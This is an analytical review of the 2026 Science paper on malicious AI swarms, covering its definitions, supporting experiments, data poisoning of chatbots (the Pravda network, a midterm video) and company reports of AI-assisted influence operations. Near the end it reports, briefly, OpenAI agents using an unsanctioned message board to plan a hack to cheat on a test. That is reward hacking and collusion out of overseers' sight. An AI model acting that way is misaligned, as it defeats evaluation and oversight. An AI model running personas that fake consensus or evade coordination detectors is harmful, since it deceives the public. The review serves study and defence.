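# "How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy": the Science paper on coordinated AI influence operations

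## The paper and its definition of a malicious AI swarm

An influence operation is an organised attempt to change what a public believes or does, usually while hiding who is behind it. Governments, parties and private firms have run such operations on social media for more than a decade, some using office workers who post under false names and others using simple automated accounts. In January 2026, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warned in the *Science* paper *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that groups of AI programs, each posing as an ordinary person, could work together to make it look as if many independent people agree when they do not. They call such a group a malicious AI swarm and the false agreement synthetic consensus.

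The article fills four pages (*Science* 391, 354–357, 22 January 2026) in the Policy Forum, the journal's section for policy arguments. It contains no experiments or new data and relies on 15 references and a supplement, so each claim is only as strong as the study behind it. At least five of the 15 references share an author with the article, which has 22 authors. Such overlap is common when a field's specialists write together, but it means the citations are not a fully independent check.

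Daniel Thilo Schroeder of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF and Jonas Kunst, professor of communication at BI Norwegian Business School, contributed equally and led the work. Their co-authors come mostly from computer science, psychology and the study of social networks, with some from political science, mathematics and management. A few are known well beyond their fields: the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, and Maria Ressa, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate who heads the Philippine news site Rappler.

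### The older vocabulary

A botnet on social media is a set of automated accounts that follow a script, for instance by reposting one slogan every hour. A troll farm does similar work with paid people, who each run several invented identities, or personas. Schroeder and colleagues blur the two when they call Russia's Internet Research Agency, whose staff posed as Americans on Twitter around the 2016 election, a "human-driven botnet". The agency was a troll farm, and the difference matters for judging what is new about a swarm.

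Coordinated inauthentic behaviour, meaning accounts that work together while pretending to be independent people, began as a platform's enforcement term. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 definition by Nathaniel Gleicher of Facebook, now Meta, which covered groups that mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. Meta has since narrowed the definition. Its *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022) required fake accounts to be "central to the operation", and its current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, also requires the operators to use adversarial methods. The term is narrower than "influence operations", because an operation in which everyone posts under a real name can still hide who is directing it. Meta's witnesses nevertheless treated the two as synonyms in testimony before the Canadian parliament, available on openparliament.ca.

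The new component is the large language model (LLM) agent. An LLM by itself produces text in response to a prompt. An agent is an LLM with memory, tools and a goal, which let it act over many steps. For example, it can read the replies to its last post, select which to answer, write and publish a response, and store a record of what happened for next time.

### From the preprint to *Science*

The first version, a preprint that appeared on 18 May 2025, had a different tone. In it, Schroeder and colleagues called malicious swarms "an imminent development" and wanted urgent action before such systems became entrenched. They wrote that a single adversary "can operate" thousands of AI personas, and that swarms may create an illusion of majority agreement "within days". In the *Science* version, they wrote that the adversary "could" operate them and dropped the phrase "within days".

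The *Science* text now describes its routes from swarms to democratic harm as "conditional claims that may materialize", chiefly where recommendation systems, advertising markets and moderation practices reward coordinated messaging. This addition matters more than the verbs. The text also says it will separate documented trends from projections, and it names trends that might counter these harms, such as growing public scepticism toward unverified content. The separation is not always clear. For example, the text still uses the plain present tense to say that AI models will absorb fabricated chatter when they are next retrained.

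The preprint's history of influence operations ran from Soviet propaganda through Brexit to the Russian effort of 2016. In the version published in *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues describe domestic political elites and parties as major drivers of disinformation alongside foreign states. They add that these politicians may be unwilling to restrict tools that help their own campaigns. This makes the problem harder, because some of the most likely users of swarms would also be writing the rules against them.

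Although some claims were softened, the paper became firmer about the contamination of AI training data, because the authors could now point to a pro-Kremlin network of websites that already seems to be doing it. The proposed remedies also changed. Most visibly, a looser network of institutions replaced a UN-backed observatory.

The two texts are easy to confuse. The file labelled "accepted version" on City Research Online, the repository of City St George's, University of London, contains the early text, with 21 authors and without Ressa. A reader who relies on it will attribute phrases to *Science* that never appeared there.

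Publicity for the paper was less cautious than the paper itself. Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst wrote of "today's swarms, now emerging" in *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, and cited as proof a Russia-linked bot farm of 968 accounts that the US Department of Justice disrupted in 2024. The farm used AI, but that alone does not make it a swarm under the paper's definition. BI Norwegian Business School's *AI swarms threaten democracy* (2026) dropped the "can" from the paper's title and said the researchers argued that the shift from simple bots to swarms had already happened.

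### The five conditions

The preprint introduced swarms through a comparison: botnets were megaphones, swarms would be adaptive conversationalists. The *Science* article has a proper definition. A malicious AI swarm is a set of AI-controlled agents that meets five conditions:

1. It maintains persistent identities and memory. An account that posed as a nurse in March is still a nurse in October, and can draw on its earlier conversations.
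2. It coordinates toward shared objectives while varying tone and content. The agents have one aim but do not repeat one another.
3. It adapts in real time to engagement (likes, shares, replies), to signals from the platform and to what people write back.
4. It operates with minimal human oversight.
5. It can deploy across platforms. The condition concerns ability, so a swarm that happens to stay on one network still qualifies.

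Read literally, the definition requires all five criteria. The authors then list five technical advances that would make a swarm effective, from decentralised coordination to round-the-clock presence, but these describe what a swarm could do and are not part of the definition.

The fourth condition is the most demanding. In the preprint, the authors expected that human operators would "still steer" swarms in the near term, with the agents making only limited adjustments of their own. The published article omits that forecast and makes minimal oversight part of the definition, so the near-term swarms described in the preprint might not qualify.

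### The revision of October 2026

Nine months after the *Science* article, Schroeder and Kunst returned to the definition with 13 new co-authors in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a paper on African politics with case studies of Mali and Ethiopia. They wanted a definition that researchers could test against data, and theirs gives a swarm five properties. Multiplicity means that there are several agents or personas rather than one content generator. Coordination means that the agents organise their actions around a shared campaign objective, even where each looks independent. Persistence means a lasting identity, memory or assigned role. Adaptation means changing behaviour in response to users, platforms, counter-messaging or political events. Collective agency means that the whole system can divide tasks, share information, revise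 tactics and shift effort with less continuous human direction than a conventional operation needs.

Each property is a matter of degree. The thresholds are also lower than in January. Identities need only be "partially" persistent, adaptation no longer has to happen in real time, the definition no longer mentions several platforms, and "minimal human oversight" has become "some degree of operational autonomy". The paper places AI-enabled influence on a scale with four levels.

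| Level | What the AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted content production | Writes, translates, summarises or varies messages | Run the operation |
| Coordinated synthetic personas | Supports distinct identities that post aligned content | Direct the accounts to a substantial degree |
| Adaptive multi-agent campaigning | Responds to engagement, changes messages or targets, coordinates across accounts | Supervise, but less |
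| Goal-revising malicious swarms | Also changes intermediate objectives, redistributes tasks and keeps the campaign going through feedback | Presumably set the overall aim |

The authors regard the top level as speculative, but they are less clear about where on the ladder swarms begin. Only the top level has "swarm" in its name, yet the level below it, adaptive multi-agent campaigning, seems to meet their definition, and elsewhere in the paper they contrast swarms only with the two lowest levels. The better reading is that swarms start at the third level. However, the authors count shifting effort between agents as part of collective agency, which every swarm should have to some degree, but mention redistributing tasks only at the top level. The paper gives no cut-off for how much reallocation is enough, so a researcher classifying real cases would have to choose one.

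### Hard cases

A troll farm staffed by people is the easiest to classify. It does not fit the opening words of either definition, because people control the accounts instead of AI, and it does not meet the January condition on oversight. It largely meets the other conditions, since its workers can keep up personas for years, vary their wording, answer critics and move between platforms. It differs from a swarm mainly in speed, cost and the number of accounts one operator can sustain, not in the kind of deception.

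A botnet that reposts on a schedule partly fits the January definition, because it needs almost no human oversight and can run on several platforms. But it fails three of the conditions because its accounts remember nothing, its content does not vary and it does not react to anyone. The October paper excludes it by name. If the owner adds a language model that rewords every repost, the messages will vary and a detector that looks for identical text will miss them. The accounts will still have no memory and ignore their audience, so the botnet will not be a swarm under either definition. Schroeder and colleagues warn in the October paper against mistaking varied messages for goal-directed reasoning.

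One person running a hundred accounts with a chatbot is much harder to classify. If the operator asks for each post and pastes it in by hand, the case does not meet the oversight criterion and belongs on one of the two lower levels of the ladder. According to the October paper, people who use generative AI to manage many accounts may be running only an AI-assisted operation. One real case is less clear. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned a commercial operator who ran more than a hundred accounts on Twitter/X and Facebook to push clients' political narratives. The operator created a persona for each account, and Claude then decided whether the account should like, share, comment on or ignore a given post, according to the clients' objectives.

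That operation had personas, a shared objective and two platforms. It is debatable whether it adapted, because choosing how to react to other people's posts is different from learning from how one's own posts perform. The degree of human oversight is also debatable, since a person set the aims and designed the identities but a model made the tactical decisions. It is also unclear whether to count a hundred agents or one model running a hundred personas. The October wording avoids this question by accepting "multiple agents or synthetic personas", but the January wording requires a set of agents, so the question remains. The operation probably belongs between the second and third levels of the ladder. The ladder is useful here because a yes-or-no definition would have to ignore either the human's role or the model's.

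Volunteers who post AI-written messages cause a different difficulty, because nobody involved has a fake account. Kunst and colleagues call the practice cyborg propaganda. An organiser issues a directive, such as opposing a tax bill, and a language model turns it into thousands of versions, each fitted to one volunteer's background and style. The volunteers approve the texts and post them under their own names, and the system tracks the response to adjust the next directive. Cyborg propaganda therefore combines real identities with synthetic wording, whereas a troll farm posts human-written text under fake identities, a botnet fakes both, and ordinary grassroots action fakes neither. Investigative reporting that Kunst and colleagues cite found one such platform, LogiVote, with confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal.

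Such a campaign can coordinate, vary its wording and adapt. It does not meet the January definition because AI does not control the accounts and a human approves each message. But each volunteer sees only one message, and nobody needs to see them all. Kunst and colleagues also describe an autopilot mode, in which AI picks the divisive issue and drafts the directive with little human involvement. Thousands of people would then have approved a post while hardly anyone supervised the campaign. The January definition does not specify whose oversight counts. The October paper treats these hybrids as a separate category and predicts that they will arrive before fully autonomous swarms. By that estimate, the more immediate danger falls outside the January definition. It may also fall outside Meta's, which requires false identities.

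It is debatable whether cyborg propaganda is wrong. Its defenders can argue that volunteers are pooling weak voices, much as a trade union does, and that AI helps people who hold a view but write badly. Kunst and colleagues accept this in principle but set four requirements: poor groups must have access on much the same terms as rich ones, volunteers must be able to see who is behind a directive, they must be able to change the text substantially, and the organiser must be identifiable and accountable. They conclude that the commercial systems fail all four. That is a sweeping verdict on a few products, some of which they know largely from marketing material, which they acknowledge shows what sellers promise and not what customers have done. The requirements are more persuasive than the verdict. Under them, much of the wrong lies in hiding who directs the campaign, and little in using AI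 to write.

Citizens who openly use AI to help them write ought to be the clear negative case, and mostly they are. They post as themselves, they check their own texts, and they pursue no common plan, so they fail on coordination and oversight. In *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues say that such tools, with clear disclosure and no impersonation, might widen participation by helping people who lack time or fluency. (They disclose in their acknowledgements that they used Grammarly, OpenAI's o3 and Claude to improve the article's language.)

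More capable help is harder to classify. Suppose each member of a party has an AI assistant that posts on their behalf, labelled as AI, and the assistants share information and argue the party's case wherever it comes up. These assistants could meet all five January conditions and show all five October properties without deceiving anyone. Only the word "malicious" excludes them, and neither definition explains that word. Both definitions of a swarm leave the reader to assume concealment, whereas Meta's rule, though it has narrowed, requires false identity.

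## How a swarm could fake public agreement and harm democracy

In their *Science* article, Schroeder and colleagues list five capabilities that they think matter for influence operations, then describe how a swarm with them could harm democracy. Their citations support some parts of the argument much better than others. They cite no studies in the two paragraphs on synthetic consensus, which is central to their argument.

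### The five capabilities

With fluid coordination, one operator could run thousands of personas without directing each of them. The agents would adapt to their surroundings and periodically synchronise with a central node. Schroeder and colleagues add that such agents might develop into loosely governed "societies" with their own norms. They rely on *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in which groups of 24 LLM agents played a naming game. Randomly paired agents each picked a letter from a list of ten, and both gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five games, but its prompt did not mention that it belonged to a group. Every group still settled on one letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models. Groups of 200 also settled on one letter.

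Ashery and colleagues then took groups that had already agreed on a letter and added agents that always gave a rival one. The share of these agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% (one agent in 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. With one model, groups that had agreed on the weaker letter dropped it even without the added agents.

The experiment shows that LLM agents can converge without central command, but not that they can divide up work or stick to a political aim. No people took part. The game also rewards agents for saying the same thing, whereas a swarm needs agents that say different things for the same purpose. An operator who wants a shared aim can write it into every prompt. Conventions that emerge by themselves might even hinder the operator, because the agents could drift away from the intended message.

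The second capability is infiltration, which means mapping a social network, finding receptive communities and winning followers there. The main study behind it, *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics* (Truong, Lou and colleagues, 2024), simulates a platform using the follower links of 10,006 real Twitter accounts, plus fake accounts equal to 5% of that number. At each step, a simulated user posts something new or reshares one of the 15 latest messages in their feed, favouring appealing, recent and popular ones. The fake accounts post only worthless content. When each user had a 10% chance of following each fake account, the average quality of what users saw fell to less than half its normal level. Flooding the network with fake accounts' posts or making those posts irresistible did less damage, leaving quality at roughly 70% of normal.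 All three tactics together reduced it to 30% of normal.

With about 500 fake accounts, ten per cent means that a typical user follows some 50 of them, alongside roughly 180 real ones. The simulation assumes that the fake accounts gain this many followers, so it cannot show that AI agents would. It also gives little evidence that precise targeting helps. Fake accounts that targeted influential users or one political side did less overall damage than those with random followers, because the bad content was concentrated in one part of the network. An operator who cares about only one community might still prefer to target it. Most importantly, the simulation measures the quality of posts, not what users believe. Truong and colleagues state that they did not explore whether fake accounts can drive a network to consensus on an opinion.

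Schroeder and colleagues also say that infiltration could work without central control. Their source, Shirado and Christakis (2017), found that simple bots behaving partly at random helped groups of people coordinate. This is evidence that a few bots can affect a whole group, but the task was cooperative and the result was helpful.

Schroeder and colleagues infer that AI agents with different faces, slang and posting rhythms would escape detectors that look for suspiciously similar activity across accounts. They cite Pacheco and colleagues (2021), who use this method to find coordinated accounts. The inference is plausible, but the 2021 study explains how the detectors work and did not test them against LLM agents.

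The *Science* paper gives no citation for self-optimisation, the idea that a swarm would post many versions of a message, see which got the best response and spread the winner, perhaps running "millions of micro-A/B tests". In the preprint, Schroeder and colleagues cited work on language models that learn from written feedback, and conceded that a swarm cannot improve without a measurable signal. This is a serious limit, because a swarm can measure likes at once but not changed minds or secret votes, so it might mostly learn how to get likes. The tests also need a large audience. Telling a 2% response rate from a 2.2% one, at the usual statistical standards, takes about 80,000 views of each version, so a million such tests would need 160 billion views. Larger differences take far fewer views to detect.

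The last capability is constant presence. Agents that run continuously could stay in a community for years and gradually change its language and identity. The source for this claim is *Machine Culture* (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2023), which broadly discusses how AI may shape cultural change but does not measure what happens to a community after agents join it.

### From faked agreement to changed minds

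The central argument can be put as four claims:

1. A swarm can look like many independent people.
2. People adjust their views to what their peers seem to think.
3. Faked agreement therefore shifts opinions and social norms.
4. As people's judgements become less independent, the public as a whole judges worse.

The first claim is easy to accept for single messages. Schroeder and colleagues cite research in which people rated AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than human-written ones. But making 500 accounts look unconnected for a year is much harder than making one post look human, and the article cites no test of whether a swarm could do it.

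The second claim has a long history in psychology. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) distinguishes informational conformity, where people assume that others are more likely to be right, from normative conformity, where they go along with a group to be accepted. A swarm could exploit both, but it is less clear whether agreement among machines has these effects. According to *More Isn't Always Better*, one earlier study suggested that users treat AI as a search tool and do not take agreement between agents as a sign of reliability, although personas that shared the participants' identities did influence them. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes two versions of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment that used robots as the group, and people conformed in only one of them. In another experiment it describes, watching a robot persuade another agent changed people's preferences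 more than direct persuasion did. Agents in a swarm could stage such conversations in public.

The most relevant experiment is *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), in which 127 people in Britain and the United States each chatted with three AI agents over four rounds and repeatedly rated their opinion and confidence. For one group, all three agents disagreed with the participant throughout. For a second, one agent disagreed and two agreed. A third group started the same way, but the two supporters changed sides one after the other. On factual questions, unanimous disagreement changed opinions fastest and most, and the gap between the first and third groups was medium to large (0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations). On questions of value, the effects were smaller and less consistent.

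This supports the second claim, but the measure counts movement away from the agents as well as towards them. The session lasted about half an hour, so the result doesn't show whether the new opinions persisted. When the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, participants often suspected coordination and held more firmly to their original view, so a swarm whose messages were too similar could backfire. Lee and Lee's results also suggest that faked agreement would work better on factual claims, such as "crime is rising", than on questions of value, such as what to do about crime, and many political disputes concern values.

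It is hard to say whether the experiment overstates or understates what a swarm could do. A covert swarm would pose as people, whose agreement may be more persuasive than that of AI agents. But a chat with three agents requires more attention than a post in a feed, which users can scroll past.

The third claim is that swarms may "tip norms into action", for which Schroeder and colleagues cite *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018). The experiment divided 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs saw a picture of a face and earned money if they gave it the same name. Once a whole group used one name, the researchers added confederates who always used another. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, on average only 6% of the other members had adopted the new name by the end.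 In the five groups with 25% or more, a majority had, and where confederates made up 25% to 27%, between 72% and 100% had. In one case, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

These groups were not much like a social network. Everyone could meet everyone else, nobody could ignore a partner, and participants had no reason to care which name won. They lost money by disagreeing, whereas people in politics often gain friends by disagreeing with the other side. Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal threshold. In further modelling, they found that a bias towards the old convention raised it only slightly, but such a bias falls well short of a conviction about abortion or immigration.

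The threshold would also be very expensive to reach on a large platform, because a quarter of ten million accounts is 2.5 million. A swarm could reach it more easily in a neighbourhood group or a small forum, where a dozen personas might be enough. The comparison therefore works badly for national opinion and best for small communities where people talk to each other repeatedly and want to fit in.

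A newer experiment, *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), mixed AI agents with 127 people recruited at Chinese universities. Partners tried to agree on a description, and the experiment varied the proportion of agents from zero to 75%. The participant numbers are consistent with one group of 24 at each proportion, with only six humans in the 75% group. That would be too few groups to locate a tipping point.

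### What copied opinions are worth

Part of the fourth claim follows from arithmetic. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that an election office lost some ballots, which is odds of 1 to 4. The reader then sees 20 posts saying that it did, each 1.2 times as likely to appear if the story is true as if it is false. If the posts are independent, the reader should multiply the odds by 1.2 twenty times, or by about 38, which raises the probability to 91%. But if one operator wrote them all, the other 19 add no evidence to the first, so the reader should multiply the odds by 1.2 only once, which raises the probability to 23%. If the operator would have told the story whether or not it was true, the posts are not evidence for it, and the probability should stay at 20%.

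Real readers do not calculate like this, and honest posters are not fully independent because many read the same news. The example shows how large the mistake could be but does not estimate its usual size.

A similar calculation applies to the "wisdom of crowds", the finding that the average of many people's estimates can beat an expert's. Averaging works because individual errors partly cancel out, and they cancel less if people make the same errors. If N people are equally accurate and r is the correlation between any two people's errors, the variance of their average is (1 + (N − 1)r)/N times that of a single estimate. The crowd is therefore worth this many independent judgements:

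N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

When r is zero, 1,000 people count as 1,000 independent judgements. When r is 0.01 they count as 91, and when r is 0.1 as only about 10. Adding more people hardly helps, because the number of independent judgements can never exceed 1/r.

This makes even slight coordination look alarming, but it also weakens the case that swarms would cause a sudden collapse, because people who share news sources and party loyalties already make correlated errors. If r is 0.1 before a swarm arrives and 0.2 afterwards, the number of effective judgements falls from about 10 to 5, rather than from 1,000 to 5. However, the formula leaves out the damage a swarm does by pushing everyone in the same direction, which shifts the average judgement in a way that a larger crowd cannot correct.

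The argument also applies only to questions that have a right answer. Voters partly judge such questions, such as whether a policy will reduce unemployment, but they also express preferences, which are not estimates that can be more or less accurate. A separate objection is that faked agreement may wrong voters by deceiving them about what their neighbours want.

### Text aimed at AI models

Operators can also fabricate text for machines to read. Schroeder and colleagues call this LLM grooming and describe it mainly as a training problem, in which swarms flood the web with chatter and developers collect it and train the next model on it. A chatbot can also pick up false claims when it searches the web to answer a question. A false claim absorbed in training may last until the developer retrains or corrects the model, while one found by search can disappear from the chatbot's answers as soon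 as better sources appear.

The article's main example is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. The same articles appear on hundreds of domains, the pages are awkward to use, and few people visit, so Schroeder and colleagues conclude that the sites are mainly meant for web crawlers, the programs that collect text for AI developers. That inference is reasonable, though a cheap and badly run propaganda operation could look much the same. The evidence also does not show that any model learned the material. To support the claim that false narratives "calcify in model weights", they cite Bowen and colleagues (2024), but that study tested harmful data in fine-tuning, a smaller round of training that adjusts an existing model, which is a different task from planting text among the huge number of web pages used for the main training.

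A case from the 2026 US midterms shows the search route more clearly. On 20 October, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a group tied to Russia. By the next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation, as Jessica Brandt reports in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026). AI Overview cited sources, but none of them mentioned the accusation.

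The models almost certainly found the claim online, because less than a day is too short for the video to have entered them through ordinary retraining. Brandt points to a "data void", a period in which a false story is available and no reliable source has yet answered it. She says it is unclear whether Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots or simply benefited from them. Neither this case, which took only one video, nor the Pravda network needed a swarm, but a swarm could make the problem worse by filling a data void with many apparently separate witnesses.

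### Other routes to harm

Harassment is the most straightforward of the further routes that Schroeder and colleagues describe. Thousands of personas could abuse a journalist or politician, adapting to the replies so that the abuse looks like spontaneous public anger. The target might leave public life before investigators identify the campaign. Harassment can work without changing anyone's opinion, so the doubts about conformity hardly apply to it.

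Swarms could also give each community its own version of events, in its own language and with its own emotional triggers, making agreement between groups harder. The preprint also claimed that such stories spread beyond an agent's direct contacts, and supported this with experiments in isolated villages. People in those villages know each other, so stories may spread less easily between strangers online.

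"How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy" describes hypothetical agents that suppress or mobilise voters by working at the edge of a social network, inferring how people intend to vote and adjusting their messages. Its source for the importance of the edge, Barberá and colleagues (2015), is a study of how real protests grow. In the most extreme scenario, which ends in "emergency" rule, swarms spread doubts about courts or electoral commissions until the public accepts a postponed election. This scenario requires the most steps, and the politicians who agreed to postpone the election would bear much of the responsibility.

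Distrust could also harm democracy in two ways. If people think machines write much of what they read, they may fall silent or move to private groups. Some swarm operators might welcome exposure because it spreads this suspicion. Genuine users could also be falsely accused of being bots. People who stay on public platforms may rely on follower counts and verification badges, which would shift attention from ordinary people to celebrities, politicians and big brands.

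These routes partly undermine synthetic consensus, which depends on people believing that the strangers in their feed are real. The more people doubt this, the less a faked majority can sway them. An operator might gain from either outcome, but the harms can't all reach full strength in the same audience, so adding them up would overstate the total.

Schroeder and colleagues concede that other trends, besides growing public scepticism, could limit the damage. Some people are moving to smaller communities, and demand for accountable journalism may recover. Platforms also have a commercial reason to act if users start to leave, although Schroeder and colleagues expect them to aim for a tolerable level of manipulation rather than eliminate it. The paper also lists some of these trends as harms. Private groups can offer better context and safety, but they expose members to fewer opposing views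 and leave moderation in private hands. Trusted news outlets can reduce noise, but they also concentrate attention. Schroeder and colleagues say the effect of this concentration on democracy may depend on how open, diverse and transparent those outlets are, which makes their forecast more honest but harder to test.

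## Whether such swarms exist and whether they would change minds

The warning in *Science* will come true only if people can build malicious AI swarms, someone uses one, and it changes what people think or do. Research since 2025 gives good reason to think such swarms can be built. AI companies have published many cases of AI-assisted influence operations, but none is clearly a swarm. Evidence on whether a swarm would change what people think or do comes mostly from settings that do not much resemble one.

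### Can anyone build one?

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest thing to a laboratory swarm, an experiment with 50 LLM agents on a simulated social network. Ten were operators instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users with profiles based on real Twitter accounts, half sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed. In one condition, the operators were given only their goal. In another, they were also given their teammates' identities. In the most elaborate condition, they conferred every five rounds to review how their posts had performed and adopt a shared list of tactics.

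Most of the difference came from telling the operators who their teammates were. The proportion of their re-shares that were of one another's posts rose from 82% to 96%, and the meetings did not raise it further. Ordinary users re-shared each operator post 0.75 times on average in the first condition, 1.02 times in the second and 1.19 times in the third, but they commented no more often, and the operators' audience became no more diverse. Orlando and colleagues conclude that agents coordinate almost as well when they know their teammates as when they plan together. This may be too strong, because they write that the agents received no guidelines for coordinating, but according to their appendix, the second condition's prompt added "explicit instructions for coordination". They also ran each condition only three times, with a single language model.

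The operators' posts were also much more alike than those of ordinary users, with an average similarity of about 0.9 against 0.62 on a measure where 1 is a perfect match. A swarm is supposed to pursue one aim in many voices, but these agents sounded nearly the same. An investigator could have spotted them fairly easily, although their task was to promote a candidate, not to avoid detection.

Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, came closer to testing whether AI can keep many voices distinct. He gave eight political personas to four small models that can run on personal computers, and had them reply to 180 Reddit discussion threads. A locally run model graded the 11,520 replies. The choice of persona affected the output more than the choice of model, and personas became more extreme when they had to answer a counter-argument. No people rated the replies, and the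 grader was a version of one of the four models tested. Each reply was a single post, so the study shows that a small model can adopt a persona, but not that it can maintain one for months.

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated whole campaigns. Three of its seven authors, Cha, Kunst and Schroeder, also co-wrote the *Science* article. One set of 13 paired runs tested effects on trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and another set of 13 pairs tested effects on trust in public institutions. Each run had 10,000 simulated civilians, and one run in each pair also had 1,000 operators guided by a manager agent. On a scale from 0 to 10, the campaigns raised trust in Russia and support for eating insects by 0.13 each and lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34, compared with the runs without operators. A run with 100,000 civilians showed only that the software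 works at that size.

These numbers say little about real persuasion, as Olejnik and colleagues themselves stress. Whenever a civilian sees a relevant post, the simulator changes their opinion by a product of seven factors:

persuasiveness × trust in the source × personal weight × repetition × topic rate × direction × confidence

The researchers set some of these factors in advance, and a language model estimates the others. This design nearly guarantees that opinions will move in the campaign's direction if the posts reach people and the model rates them as relevant. The simulator is more useful for comparing campaigns under stated assumptions than for showing that any campaign works.

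Coordination among far more agents has already happened by accident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that used an unsanctioned message board to plan a hack. About 1,200 agents used the board, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. The agents planned the hack to cheat on a test, not to influence the public.

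Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, considers the threat plausible. That seems right on the technical side, and perhaps a little cautious. Agents can keep up a persona for a post, work towards a common goal and respond to feedback, but nobody has publicly shown a system that does all of this among real people for months undetected.

### What investigators have found

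Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used Claude. OpenAI has published several similar reports. Both companies rate reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content confined to one community on one platform, to Category Six. Neither company uses the four-level ladder from the October 2026 paper, so the levels below are a judgement based on their descriptions.

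| Operation | What the AI did | Reach | Level on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-run radio operation, Central African Republic | Wrote scripts, posts and staff contracts | Four | 1 |
| Russian state-media desks | Wrote and adapted news copy | No rating | 1 |
| Iranian state institutions | Drafted campaign plans, personas and posts | Three | 1 |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Wrote stories in automated batches | Three | 1 |
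| Kenyan political posts | Wrote tweets, 50 at a time | One | 1 |
| French advertising agency's network | Wrote for about 70 fake news sites with linked accounts | Two | 2 |
| Malaysian election platform | Helped build and run about 1,000 fake accounts | Two | 2 |
| UAE-directed campaign | Worked from a standing doctrine file; about 300 fake accounts | Three | 2 |
| Network linked to the Iranian opposition group MEK | Impersonated an activist in live chats, with lasting memory | Two | Between 2 and 3 |
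| Russian "International Burke Institute" | Wrote promotional posts and replies | Low Three | 1 |
| Russian front in Latin America | Wrote internal reports and fake leaked documents | Five | 1 |

The MEK-linked network came closest to a swarm. Its operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know Claude was writing. The agent kept long-term memory files and could produce content without a person directing each session. But a committee approved material, and Anthropic could not establish how much central control anyone had over the network.

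The Bangladeshi case shows why automation alone is a poor test. One man's software produced at least 300 false stories and queued videos for publication up to a month ahead, with hardly any supervision. It belongs at the bottom of the ladder because it used no personas and did not adapt to its audience, even though it needed less human labour than some operations above it.

Operations on higher levels did not reach more people. The Russian operation in the Central African Republic had a radio station, and the one in Latin America had a fake research centre. Local staff wrote much of the centre's research, and Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes them as apparently unaware of their Russian employer. This was the first operation at Category Five that OpenAI had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian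 and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). An Iranian operation in the same OpenAI report, also on the lowest level, placed almost 100 articles under false bylines. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that campaigns which planted stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those relying on fake accounts. The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages but drew little visible response.

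This pattern fits the theory poorly, although the companies see only part of what operators do. Anthropic stopped several operations before they could find an audience, and it can't follow content once it leaves Claude. Operators who run their own models, as Olejnik imagines, would not appear in such reports. He argued in 2025 that covert operators had good reason to avoid other companies' servers, but the Russian, Iranian and Emirati cases show that state-linked operators use them anyway. Anthropic also chose cases that were notable and new, so it would probably have included a full swarm if it had found one.

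Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) describes leaked internal files from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that seems to have used generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Lawfare later presented these operations as already deployed and sophisticated. A company's files can describe what it hopes to do as well as what it has done, so GoLaxy is hard to place on the ladder without records of what its accounts did.

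The US midterms of November 2026 have not produced a clear example either. The false video about James Talarico was a single item, so it belongs on the first level. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two clusters of accounts that were probably Chinese. Detailed studies of an election can take years, so a swarm in the midterms could still come to light.

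In October, Schroeder and colleagues wrote that there was "no clear evidence" of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale, whereas the publicity in January had described such swarms as already emerging. The researchers expect hybrid campaigns first, including cyborg propaganda, because people still supply local knowledge, credibility and access to accounts. One reason people are still needed is that models perform unevenly in many African languages, and a grammatical sentence may still sound wrong to its intended audience. The cases in the table fit this forecast well.

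### Would a swarm change minds?

The most careful study of a real operation predates LLM agents. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Nature Communications*, linked surveys of about 1,500 American Twitter users to posts from Russia's Internet Research Agency that could have appeared in their timelines before the 2016 election. One per cent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure. The most exposed were mainly strong Republicans, and exposure had no detectable relationship with changes in opinions, polarisation or votes.

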